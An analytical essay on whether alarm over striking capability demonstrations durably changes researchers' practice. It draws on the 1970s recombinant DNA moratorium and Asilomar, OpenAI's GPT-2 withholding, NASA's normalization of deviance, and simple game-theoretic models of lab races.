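# Do striking capability demonstrations change the behavior of the researchers who build them?

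## The question and how to judge an answer

Scientists and engineers alarmed by what they had made, or were about to make, have sometimes stopped work, held back results or called for rules. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, several of whom were doing such work themselves, asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Their concern, set out in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", yet researchers everywhere complied, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It withheld the full version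 for fear that people would use it to deceive or abuse others, but published it nine months later.

The biologists halted experiments in 1974, while OpenAI continued its work and used its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), to invite applications for jobs working on "cutting-edge language models". But the biologists intended their halt to be temporary, and *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that twenty years later most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation. Whether alarm changed anyone's behavior therefore depends on what counts as a change and how long afterward it is assessed.

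### Terms

A *capability demonstration* is a result showing that something people thought impossible, distant or impractical can now be done. Its *builders* are the people who produced the result and the organization they worked for. They do not always agree with one another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, halted a recombinant DNA experiment in his laboratory in 1971. Janet Mertz, the graduate student whose project it was, recalls in a history podcast, Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), that she had no say in the decision.

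*Insider alarm* is worry about a result's dangers, voiced by its builders or by close colleagues in the same field. A *practice change* is an observable change in what researchers do, such as which experiments they run, what they publish or whom they let inspect their work. An anxious speech is not a practice change. A *moratorium*, an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research, counts as a practice change if researchers obey it.

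A *lasting change* is a change in practice that is still in force five years later or, for recent cases, when the next comparable result arrives. The five-year cutoff is arbitrary, and a different one would reclassify some cases. The second test suits AI because the next comparable result forces the builders to decide again whether to keep the change, without the novelty that alarmed them the first time.

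### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a bacterial experiment and a language model:

1. Who was alarmed?
2. Did the alarm come before or after the result?
3. What practice changed?
4. How long did the change last?
5. What ended or preserved it?

The worry sometimes comes from people other than the builders. The warning that led Berg to stop in 1971 came from Robert Pollack, a younger virologist who heard Mertz describe the project at a summer course and then telephoned Berg. Berg thought the call was outrageous. Pollack's field was close enough to Berg's for this to count as insider alarm, even though he worked outside Berg's laboratory. When the alarm comes from legislators or journalists, a change in practice shows that researchers respond to pressure, which is a different finding.

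Timing matters because a demonstration cannot cause an alarm that came before it. Berg stopped before anyone in the laboratory had put the virus genes into bacteria. Before an atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. In a 2015 history covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Grace credits Szilárd with limited or ambiguous success at best.

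Researchers can also express alarm publicly and change very little. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, who had isolated a single gene from a bacterium at Harvard, called a press conference and denounced their own result. Shapiro announced that he was quitting science, but according to Distillations, other scientists largely carried on.

It is easy to misjudge how long a change lasts by looking too soon or in only one place. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied AI systems that organizations had dropped, and had to discard many apparent cases because the organization had not fully abandoned the system. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. It is even harder to find out why a change ended or lasted, because people who relax a rule seldom write down all their reasons.

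### Four kinds of change

Researchers alarmed by their own demonstration can stop the work, withhold results, work more safely or change their research goals. They can do any of these without the others, and some of these changes may last longer than others.

The 1974 letter asked colleagues to stop only a narrow set of experiments. For a further type, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, it asked them only to weigh their plans carefully. About seven months later, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. Whether the alarm seemed to be fading or to have taken hold in 1976 would have depended on whether someone counted halted experiments or read the new laboratory rules.

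Withholding a result limits who can use it but leaves the builders free to build a stronger one. OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model and its training code and data, but did not promise to avoid training larger models.

Changed goals are the hardest to see, because a scientist who picks another topic leaves only a different list of publications, while a halted experiment may leave letters. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), Kempner, Merz and Bosk interviewed 41 academic researchers about work that they and their colleagues avoid. One, a drug and alcohol researcher, described a colleague who left the field after losing state funding for a study of controlled drinking. That was a lasting change of goals, but public controversy, rather than worry about the result, caused it.

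### Two explanations for fading

A restriction may disappear because evidence showed the danger to be small. It may also disappear while the danger remains as uncertain as before, because the research promised money or prestige and researchers got used to it. A sensible precaution should be lifted in the first case, but skeptics of scientific self-restraint expect the second. A simple count of lasting changes would not distinguish between them.

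Serious accounts disagree about why the controls on recombinant DNA research were loosened. Berg and Singer, who had helped to organize the Asilomar conference, say that the guidelines began strict and loosened as knowledge accumulated, and that scientists have since run millions of experiments without incident. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain and argues that "the exertion of social interests" settled the matter, not the resolution of technical problems. Wright counts governments, companies and the scientists themselves among those interests.

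Neither account is complete. The safety record is strong evidence that the danger was small, but officials began to loosen the rules before most of it existed, so it cannot explain why they began. Interests would have favored loosening the rules whether or not the danger was real. They can also help explain why a halt starts. Kempner and colleagues describe moratoria partly as a way to reassure the public so that scientists keep their funding and autonomy and fend off outside regulation.

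A private letter shows how mixed the motives can be. By early 1978 Berg had come to think the hazards were much smaller than he had feared, and he was preparing a public statement. Daniel Nathans, another signer of the 1974 letter, wrote to him in February that he agreed with the statement and found it timely. In the next sentence Nathans (1978) mentioned that two congressmen had drafted a new bill. Berg's change of mind may have been sincere and well founded, but it was also useful at that moment.

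GPT-2 presents the same difficulty. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is evidence about the danger. In the same post, it also mentioned that larger language models had come out since August and that motivated people could replicate such models. Withholding a model protects hardly anyone once others have published a comparable one, however dangerous it is.

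Stated reasons can also be incomplete. Chappidi and Singh note that critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, had objected to its potential for misinformation, but when the university dropped it, a spokesperson publicly cited the cost of maintaining it.

Loosened rules are more likely to be due to evidence if someone ran a test that could have come out badly and the rules were loosened only where it came out well. Self-interest is more likely if the loosening came before any results, or depended more on how burdensome a rule was than on the risk. It also matters who changed their minds, because agreement from people with nothing to gain is more convincing than agreement from the builders.

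### The selection problem

An engineer who worries and says nothing leaves no record, and a team that argues about a result in a meeting and then drops it usually leaves none either. People remember the famous cases because someone acted, so those cases probably make alarm look more likely to lead to action than it is. Berg's halt in 1971 went almost unnoticed at the time, and might have stayed obscure if he had not led the committee that wrote the 1974 letter.

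The bias can also run the other way, because quiet restraint goes unrecorded, as quiet indifference does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher replicated GPT-2 in 2019 and announced on Twitter that he would publish his version. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private. Outsiders know about this decision because he had already announced his plan to publish. Nobody knows how many others built a copy without telling anyone.

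Chappidi and Singh offer a rough measure of how far a public record can mislead. In a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies they found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned a system, and 77 of these came after deployment. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems, many of which had ended earlier, while the team was still defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. The reasons differed even more:

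| | Public database | Practitioner survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17 |
| Cases in which ethical concerns played a part | 81 | 3 |

In five of the 17 survey cases, the system went ahead although the respondent thought the organization should have dropped it. The survey had only 28 usable responses, and most of the systems were ordinary working tools rather than capability demonstrations, but its results differ too much from the public cases to ignore. Someone who read only the public cases would think that organizations stop late and mostly for ethical reasons.

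Some collections include only cases with a particular outcome. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers episodes in which someone passed up a valuable technology out of concern for harms that would fall on others. Such a list can prove that restraint happens and suggest what favors it, but it can't be used to estimate how often restraint happens, because it leaves out the episodes in which nobody held back.

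### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models can show what people would do under given incentives. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, modeled a technology race in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Such a model can reveal a possibility that few people would have guessed, but finding out whether any laboratory behaves that way requires observation.

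Only long-run history can meet the five-year test, and it lets us follow an episode from the first worry to the last rule. But we have no version of the 1970s without the 1974 letter to compare with, and some of the best witnesses, including Berg, were also defending their own conduct.

Release records are the dated announcements and files a company issues when it publishes or withholds a model. They establish what happened and when, but are weaker evidence of why. OpenAI's longer account of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives several reasons for publishing: minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits people had found in the smaller models, and discussions with partners and other fields. It does not show which reason was decisive. The lack of observed misuse also does not prove much, because, as OpenAI conceded, the company "cannot be aware of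 all threats".

Self-reports can reveal decisions that no archive records. They also show how much researchers' practice can differ from their principles. In the *Forbidden Knowledge* interviews, 28 of the 41 researchers agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. Yet most could name areas that they believed their field could not or should not study. About half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more felt constrained by unspoken rules, according to a CBS News report on an earlier paper from the same interviews. Fewer than half of the 95 people Kempner and colleagues approached took part, and only one participant was a computer scientist. Interviews also cannot identify research that nobody thought of.

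People watching AI companies now can compare a company's promise with what it does the following month, which historians can seldom do. They cannot yet show that a change has lasted, and the companies control much of what outsiders see. A pause that looks firm today may prove temporary, as Uber's pause in self-driving tests did after the 2018 crash in Tempe.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that such comparisons help even when the technologies differ a good deal. They supply concepts, show which policies failed, and get people to take ambitious proposals seriously. Copying a policy outright or predicting behavior requires a much closer match between the two cases. The biologists of 1974 showed that researchers can stop their work, but whether an AI company would do the same depends on how closely its funding, rivals and regulators resemble those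 of a university laboratory in the 1970s.

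## Theory: why alarm might last or fade

Funding, rivals and regulators could weaken or sustain researchers' alarm. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have described several other forces, mostly in studies of spacecraft, people in rooms filling with smoke, and hypothetical companies. These forces leave different evidence, so the records of a company whose staff got used to a danger should differ from those of a company whose staff stayed worried but feared a rival.

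### Getting used to danger

*Habituation* is the weakening of a reaction to something that keeps happening without consequences. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that by the last one she hardly worried about fire. Researchers who work every day with a system that once frightened them may calm down in the same way, without learning anything new about the danger.

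Organizations can also get used to a danger, even when everyone in them is conscientious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Vaughan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, failed. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA first accepted one O-ring anomaly and then more and more, until flying with damaged seals was routine.

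Each step toward the *Challenger* disaster looked sensible at the time, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers could examine the seals only after a shuttle had landed. When they found damage, they worked out the cause and applied a fix, such as heat-resistant putty. The shuttle then flew again, and it kept coming back. Before the last launch, the engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers, and *Challenger* took off at 36°F. Vaughan searched the archives expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

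*System Effects* (Vaughan) explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one, and others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat foam losses as a maintenance problem, even though they violated the design requirements. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle program manager said. Different people were in charge by then, which suggests that the habit came from the organization more than from any individual.

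*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. It points to the pressure to release products, the habit of treating each uneventful release as proof of safety, the distance between safety staff and decision-makers, and the companies' influence over the standards that bind them. The accidents it draws on show how drift works but, as it acknowledges, not how often drift ends in disaster. The comparison is also inexact because NASA's foam losses broke a written requirement, while AI companies are still writing theirs. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company has lowered a standard or corrected it. It would be clearer evidence of drift if a company accepted a test result that its earlier policy had treated as a reason to stop.

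### Rewards, careers and departures

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, described a different influence on researchers at a closed hearing on his security clearance in April 1954. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said in testimony reproduced in the US Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, adding that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. In 1949, Oppenheimer had led a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. He told the hearing that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known about the design that emerged in 1951. The weapon was no less dangerous by then, but the physics had become more attractive. A technical advance can therefore weaken alarm as well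 as cause it, although Oppenheimer was defending his own record when he testified.

Careers and money also give researchers reasons to continue. A researcher who has spent ten years on one method, or who owns shares in the company that sells it, loses personally by stopping, while everyone shares the benefit.

An organization's average level of alarm can also fall because alarmed people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are alarmed and rate their worry at 8 out of 10, while the other 80 rate theirs at 2. If half of the alarmed researchers leave, the alarmed share falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent, and the average rating falls from 3.2 to about 2.7. If the lab then fills the ten vacancies with people who also rate their worry at 2, the average falls to 2.6. Newcomers who do have doubts may keep quiet. Vaughan notes that they often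 go along once they learn that "this is the way we do it here".

Two staff surveys a year apart could not distinguish this from reassurance. Telling them apart would require following the same people over time, including those who left. The example is broadly realistic, since Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left several leading AI companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. The number of quietly alarmed people who leave is unknown, and a company with a reputation for caution may attract worried applicants to replace them.

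### Competition between two labs

A lab may continue because of a rival even if all its staff remain alarmed. Suppose two labs have both seen an alarming result and must choose whether to hold back or continue. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to Lab A and then to Lab B, counting both profit and danger.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
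| **Lab A goes on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going on and 3 by holding back. If B goes on, A gets 1 by going on and 0 by holding back. Going on is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both go on and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side cares about its capability relative to its opponent's, so a country that pauses alone falls behind immediately, while the danger it avoids lies in the future. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing companies and finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down fails for a similar reason. Once all the labs have slowed to the agreed speed, each would gain by speeding up again.

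An outside rule can change the result. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for going on, A's payoff from going on falls from 4 to 2 when B holds back, and from 1 to −1 when B goes on. Holding back is then better for A in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every violation. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 2.

Verification can help when the labs choose repeatedly. Alone, it would not help with a single choice, because A does better by going on even when it can see that B is holding back. Suppose the labs choose every month, do not know when the race will end, and look a year ahead. Each holds back until it discovers that the other has gone on, and then goes on too. A year of mutual restraint is worth 36 to each lab. If A cheats and B notices after one month, A gets 4 once and then 1 for eleven months, a total of 15. If B takes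 nine months to notice, A gets 39, so it does better by cheating. Inspectors who shorten the delay can therefore make a promise to hold back credible without punishing anyone.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the same conclusion about delay with a much fuller model, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. They also find that the firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. When the risk is in between, either pattern can sustain itself.

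Alarm can affect whether labs have a reason to make a safety pact, because they act on the risk they believe in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always take the unsafe option earn more than two who always take the safe one, unless unsafe play carries more than about a 13 percent risk of losing everything. Two labs that put that risk at 20 percent have a reason to make a pact. They lose that reason if they get used to the danger and lower their estimate to 10 percent, however good the inspectors are.

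One lab's restraint can change its rivals' behavior. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times the stake, and speed up if it is less. The common claim that pausing alone is pointless because rivals would carry on as before therefore needs evidence.

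### Why a change might last

Researchers who build a striking demonstration have seen the result for themselves, so they cannot easily dismiss it as hype. That could keep them worried after other people have lost interest. But they also know the system's flaws better than outsiders do, and may find it less frightening for that reason.

Reputation can hold people to a position. Vaughan observes that once others in an organization know about a decision, the people who made it become committed to it and find it harder to reverse. At NASA this helped a dangerous habit persist, but it could equally help a cautious one persist. For example, a scientist who has publicly called for restraint needs a good explanation for abandoning it.

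Fear of outside regulation, which Kempner and colleagues saw behind some moratoria, can also sustain restraint, but only while lawmakers seem likely to act.

Researchers can turn worry early into committees, funding conditions or technical routines, so that precautions don't depend on anyone staying worried. Grace explains why this works for fire drills. A dean who requires students to leave a dormitory whenever the alarm sounds doesn't look frightened, because the dean wrote the rule in advance and at a distance, and the students don't look frightened because they are only following the rule. Similarly, a biologist who uses a safety cabinet because a grant requires it doesn't have to believe the experiment is dangerous.

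NASA's experience shows how such arrangements can fail. After *Challenger*, the agency began recording all anomalies, admitted engineers to every stage of the launch review and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the safety offices at its centers still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Later budget cuts reversed the increase in safety staff, and successful flights made those cuts seem reasonable. After *Columbia*, the investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules. A committee's survival is therefore weak evidence of lasting change unless the committee has independent funding and still sometimes stops work.

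### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" against some people's hope that one dramatic enough result will make everyone take the dangers of AI seriously. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

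Yudkowsky's essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

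Yudkowsky argues that no AI result short of AGI will be a decisive warning, because people can always reply that the task was easier than it looked. That was partly true of chess, which a computer mastered in 1997, and critics could say the same of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players. Experts are also unreliable judges of how soon a breakthrough will come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped achieve it. AI researchers tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone waiting for a decisive warning will act too late, and that people capable of responding well to one have probably already begun to act.

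Grace agrees that people hold back in company, but doubts that fire alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. Grace argues that the response to danger usually builds gradually, as when one person mentions a smell, another agrees and a third goes to look. Evidence that anyone can point to, such as a survey or a program's output, makes each step less embarrassing. One of Grace's examples is recombinant DNA, where concern spread from a few people to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed it until the end. Grace adds that people can build alarms, for instance by agreeing in advance on a measurement and what to do when it reaches a certain level.

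A commenter on Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives without something like a fire alarm, and gave the international response to Covid-19 as a counterexample. The recombinant DNA case does not settle the question. Concern did spread gradually, as Grace says, but the 1974 letter worked rather like an alarm, because other scientists could agree with its respected signers without looking timid.

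Later events could still favor one account over the other. Yudkowsky's would be weakened if a single result led companies that had disagreed about the danger to slow down together before anyone was hurt. It is strengthened whenever a striking result leads only to a new argument about what the result means. Grace's account implies that each result should make it easier for the next group of people to act, so several in a row that left practice unchanged would count against it. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies endorsed slowing AI development. That looks like the escalation Grace describes, but Yudkowsky also expected more people to voice concern as AGI approached, so the companies' later actions are better evidence than these statements.

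### Predictions

The other mechanisms make predictions that historical records, surveys and company documents can test:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same people worry less as time passes, without new safety evidence | Worry stays level through years without an accident |
| Normalization of deviance | Standards loosen in small steps after uneventful work, and staff follow procedure throughout | Standards loosen only after tests that could have come out badly |
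| Technical attraction and personal stakes | Restraint is weakest where the next result is most exciting or profitable | Builders give up results that would have made their careers |
| Attrition | Average worry falls, but individuals' views do not change | The people who stay become less worried |
| Competition | Builders resume work or publish soon after a rival catches up | Builders hold back for years while rivals go on |
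| Direct knowledge | Builders stay worried longer than colleagues who only read about the result | Colleagues stay worried longer than builders |
| Reputation | People who warned publicly hold back longer than equally worried people who kept quiet | Public warners resume as soon as the others |
| Fear of regulation | Restraint weakens when legislation fails | Restraint continues after the threat has passed |
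| Early conversion into routines | Rules with independent funding outlast the worry that produced them | Rules disappear as quickly as personal promises |

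## Long-run history: recombinant DNA from 1971 to today

Recombinant DNA research is more than fifty years old, so we can see which precautions lasted after the worry that prompted them had faded. To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut the DNA of two organisms with enzymes and join the pieces. They usually attach the gene they want to study to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene each time it divides, so one cell grows into a colony carrying identical copies, or clones, of that gene. The bacteria may also make the protein that the gene encodes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, suggested in 1969 that bacteria could produce human hormones this way. Drug companies now make insulin with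 engineered microbes.

### A student's plan and a telephone call

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in other animals. Janet Mertz joined the laboratory in December 1970. She planned to copy SV40 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and then return them to mammalian cells to learn what each gene did. In June 1971 she went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York for a three-week course on animal cells and viruses. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, led a discussion of safety, and Mertz told the class that her laboratory was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering".

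*E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumor genes might escape and spread among people. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he thought the experiment would be "a real disaster" if one of the viruses then in use turned out to cause cancer in humans.

Yi reports that Berg at first saw no real danger and hoped the work would help explain cancer. In October 1971 David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to plasmid DNA in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. That winter Berg consulted Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had taken part in safety discussions about biological weapons, and suspended the next step, putting the molecule into living cells. Early in 1972 Berg assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to clone SV40 in *E. coli*.

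Pollack was therefore objecting to a plan, about four months before the molecule existed and two years before anyone showed that bacteria would copy an animal's genes.

Accounts of the episode differ on whether Berg planned to put the molecules into bacteria and on who stopped the project. The National Library of Medicine states that Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria deliberately. Yi's version is more convincing because it draws on a 1977 interview in which Mertz described that plan. According to a note on Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Janet Mertz Collection*, Berg imposed the halt, but Yi reports that Mertz told Berg she would not continue. Both can be true if she gave up her own project before Berg closed the whole line of work.

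Mertz also worried about misuse. As a student at MIT, she had taken a course with the biologist Ethan Signer, who warned that people might use gene manipulation for eugenics or war. She recalled thinking that scientists should not develop genetic engineering at all. Pollack's worry about infection was easier to turn into laboratory rules, and it was the one that shaped what followed.

In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that a single enzyme left "sticky" ends on DNA, which let researchers easily join almost any two pieces. Mertz used the method to make a molecule that bacteria could probably have copied. At a meeting that August someone asked whether she had tried it, and she replied that she had sterilized the material because of the possible hazard. She could have been the first person to clone a gene, but she gave up recombinant DNA work and turned to other methods of studying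 tumor viruses. She still found the work exciting, and when others succeeded in 1973 she wrote to a colleague, "Think of the possibilities."

### From one laboratory to the whole field

Berg had halted only his own laboratory's work with tumor-virus genes, and scientists elsewhere soon overtook him. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the sticky-ends method to join two bacterial plasmids, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone DNA from a frog. Berg did not know about the experiment until it was finished. He was upset, partly because it ended his group's lead.

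This looks like the two-laboratory game, in which whoever holds back alone loses, although the first halt influenced the people who went ahead. Morrow had watched Mertz give up her experiment, and chose frog genes partly because they were much less likely to raise safety concerns.

The new method also let people with little experience of dangerous microbes use the technique. Berg kept getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he described as "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). When he asked about the danger, he found that they had not considered it. Some were planning the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that he had given up, and he was "really shocked", he told Time's *Doomsday*. In this case a capability demonstration did increase alarm, mainly because an existing worry now applied to many more laboratories.

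Boyer had announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Several people there saw the danger at once. A majority voted to send a letter alerting the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to publish it. In the letter, the meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a study committee. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee met at MIT in April 1974.

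Berg's committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that July. Its members asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

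They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, as did David Baltimore, a virologist who set aside his own plans to use the technique on polio.

### How well researchers observed the halt

There is no known breach of the 1974 halt. Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI, partly to see what it might teach people worried about AI. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), she concludes that researchers universally observed the halt, even though many disagreed with it.

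That is impressive for a request with no legal force, but the evidence is limited. Grace quotes Berg as a source, and Berg had reason to be proud of the result. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a researcher who quietly broke the halt might have escaped notice. The halt was also easy to bear. It lasted about seven months and left most of the field free to continue, and its organizers had kept the list of halted experiments short partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another.

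The halt did not cover commerce. In November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had been among the scientists who asked colleagues to wait. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the international meeting and feared that news of it would derail the safety discussions. Cohen maintained that Stanford had taken the initiative and that he would not gain personally.

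### The Asilomar meeting

Berg and four colleagues organized the Asilomar meeting of February 24 to 27, 1975. They invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its possible hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Alex Capron, one of the few lawyers there, remembers scientists lining up at a payphone to tell their laboratories about the latest advances. They were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work", he told Michigan Public in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

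The scientists struggled to agree on how large the risks were. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the halt lifted, with or without guidelines. On the last night, the lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if an experiment hurt someone. This frightened the audience, and the organizers stayed up late drafting a compromise.

The organizers had hoped to avoid a vote because they doubted the meeting would reach a consensus, but the participants insisted and approved the main recommendations almost unanimously. Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against the document. Cohen later complained that "people who had contrary positions were afraid to say so". Neither Cohen, who had a patent pending and disliked the whole process, nor the organizers were neutral.

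*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: researchers should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organizers admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

The participants described four levels of risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature carried minimal risk. DNA from cold-blooded animals required low-risk precautions, while DNA from mammals and birds required moderate-risk ones because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They also advised against some experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria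 that might make a harmful product. The 1974 letter had not mentioned large cultures, so in at least this respect the participants asked for more restraint than the letter had, even as they ended the halt.

The organizers expected standards to be stricter at first and to change as people learned more. Because the later loosening was part of this plan, it does not by itself show that the alarm had faded.

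### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as temporary rules, released its own guidelines on June 23, 1976, and published them officially in July. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of *physical containment*, meaning equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. They also set a level of *biological containment*, meaning the use of bacteria that would probably die if they got out. The National Library of Medicine describes the levels as follows:

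| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols (fine airborne droplets) |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonize the human gut |
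| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also checked by feeding it to animals |

Physical and biological containment reinforced each other. If a spill released a billion EK2 bacteria, researchers could expect about ten to survive. The Asilomar organizers had therefore proposed that better biological containment should sometimes allow simpler physical containment, which gave researchers a reason to develop safer bacteria.

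The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could withhold money from institutions that broke them, and it funded most of the research. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but Grace found that companies complied, and more rigorously than most universities, because they feared lawsuits and had more money to spend on safety. Part of the evidence comes from Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar.

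### A breach at UCSF

The best-known breach came within a year, in January 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene with the plasmid pBR322. The NIH had approved the plasmid but had not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich mistakenly thought approval was enough. According to Yi, the laboratory discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones until March 3. The researchers eventually destroyed the clones.

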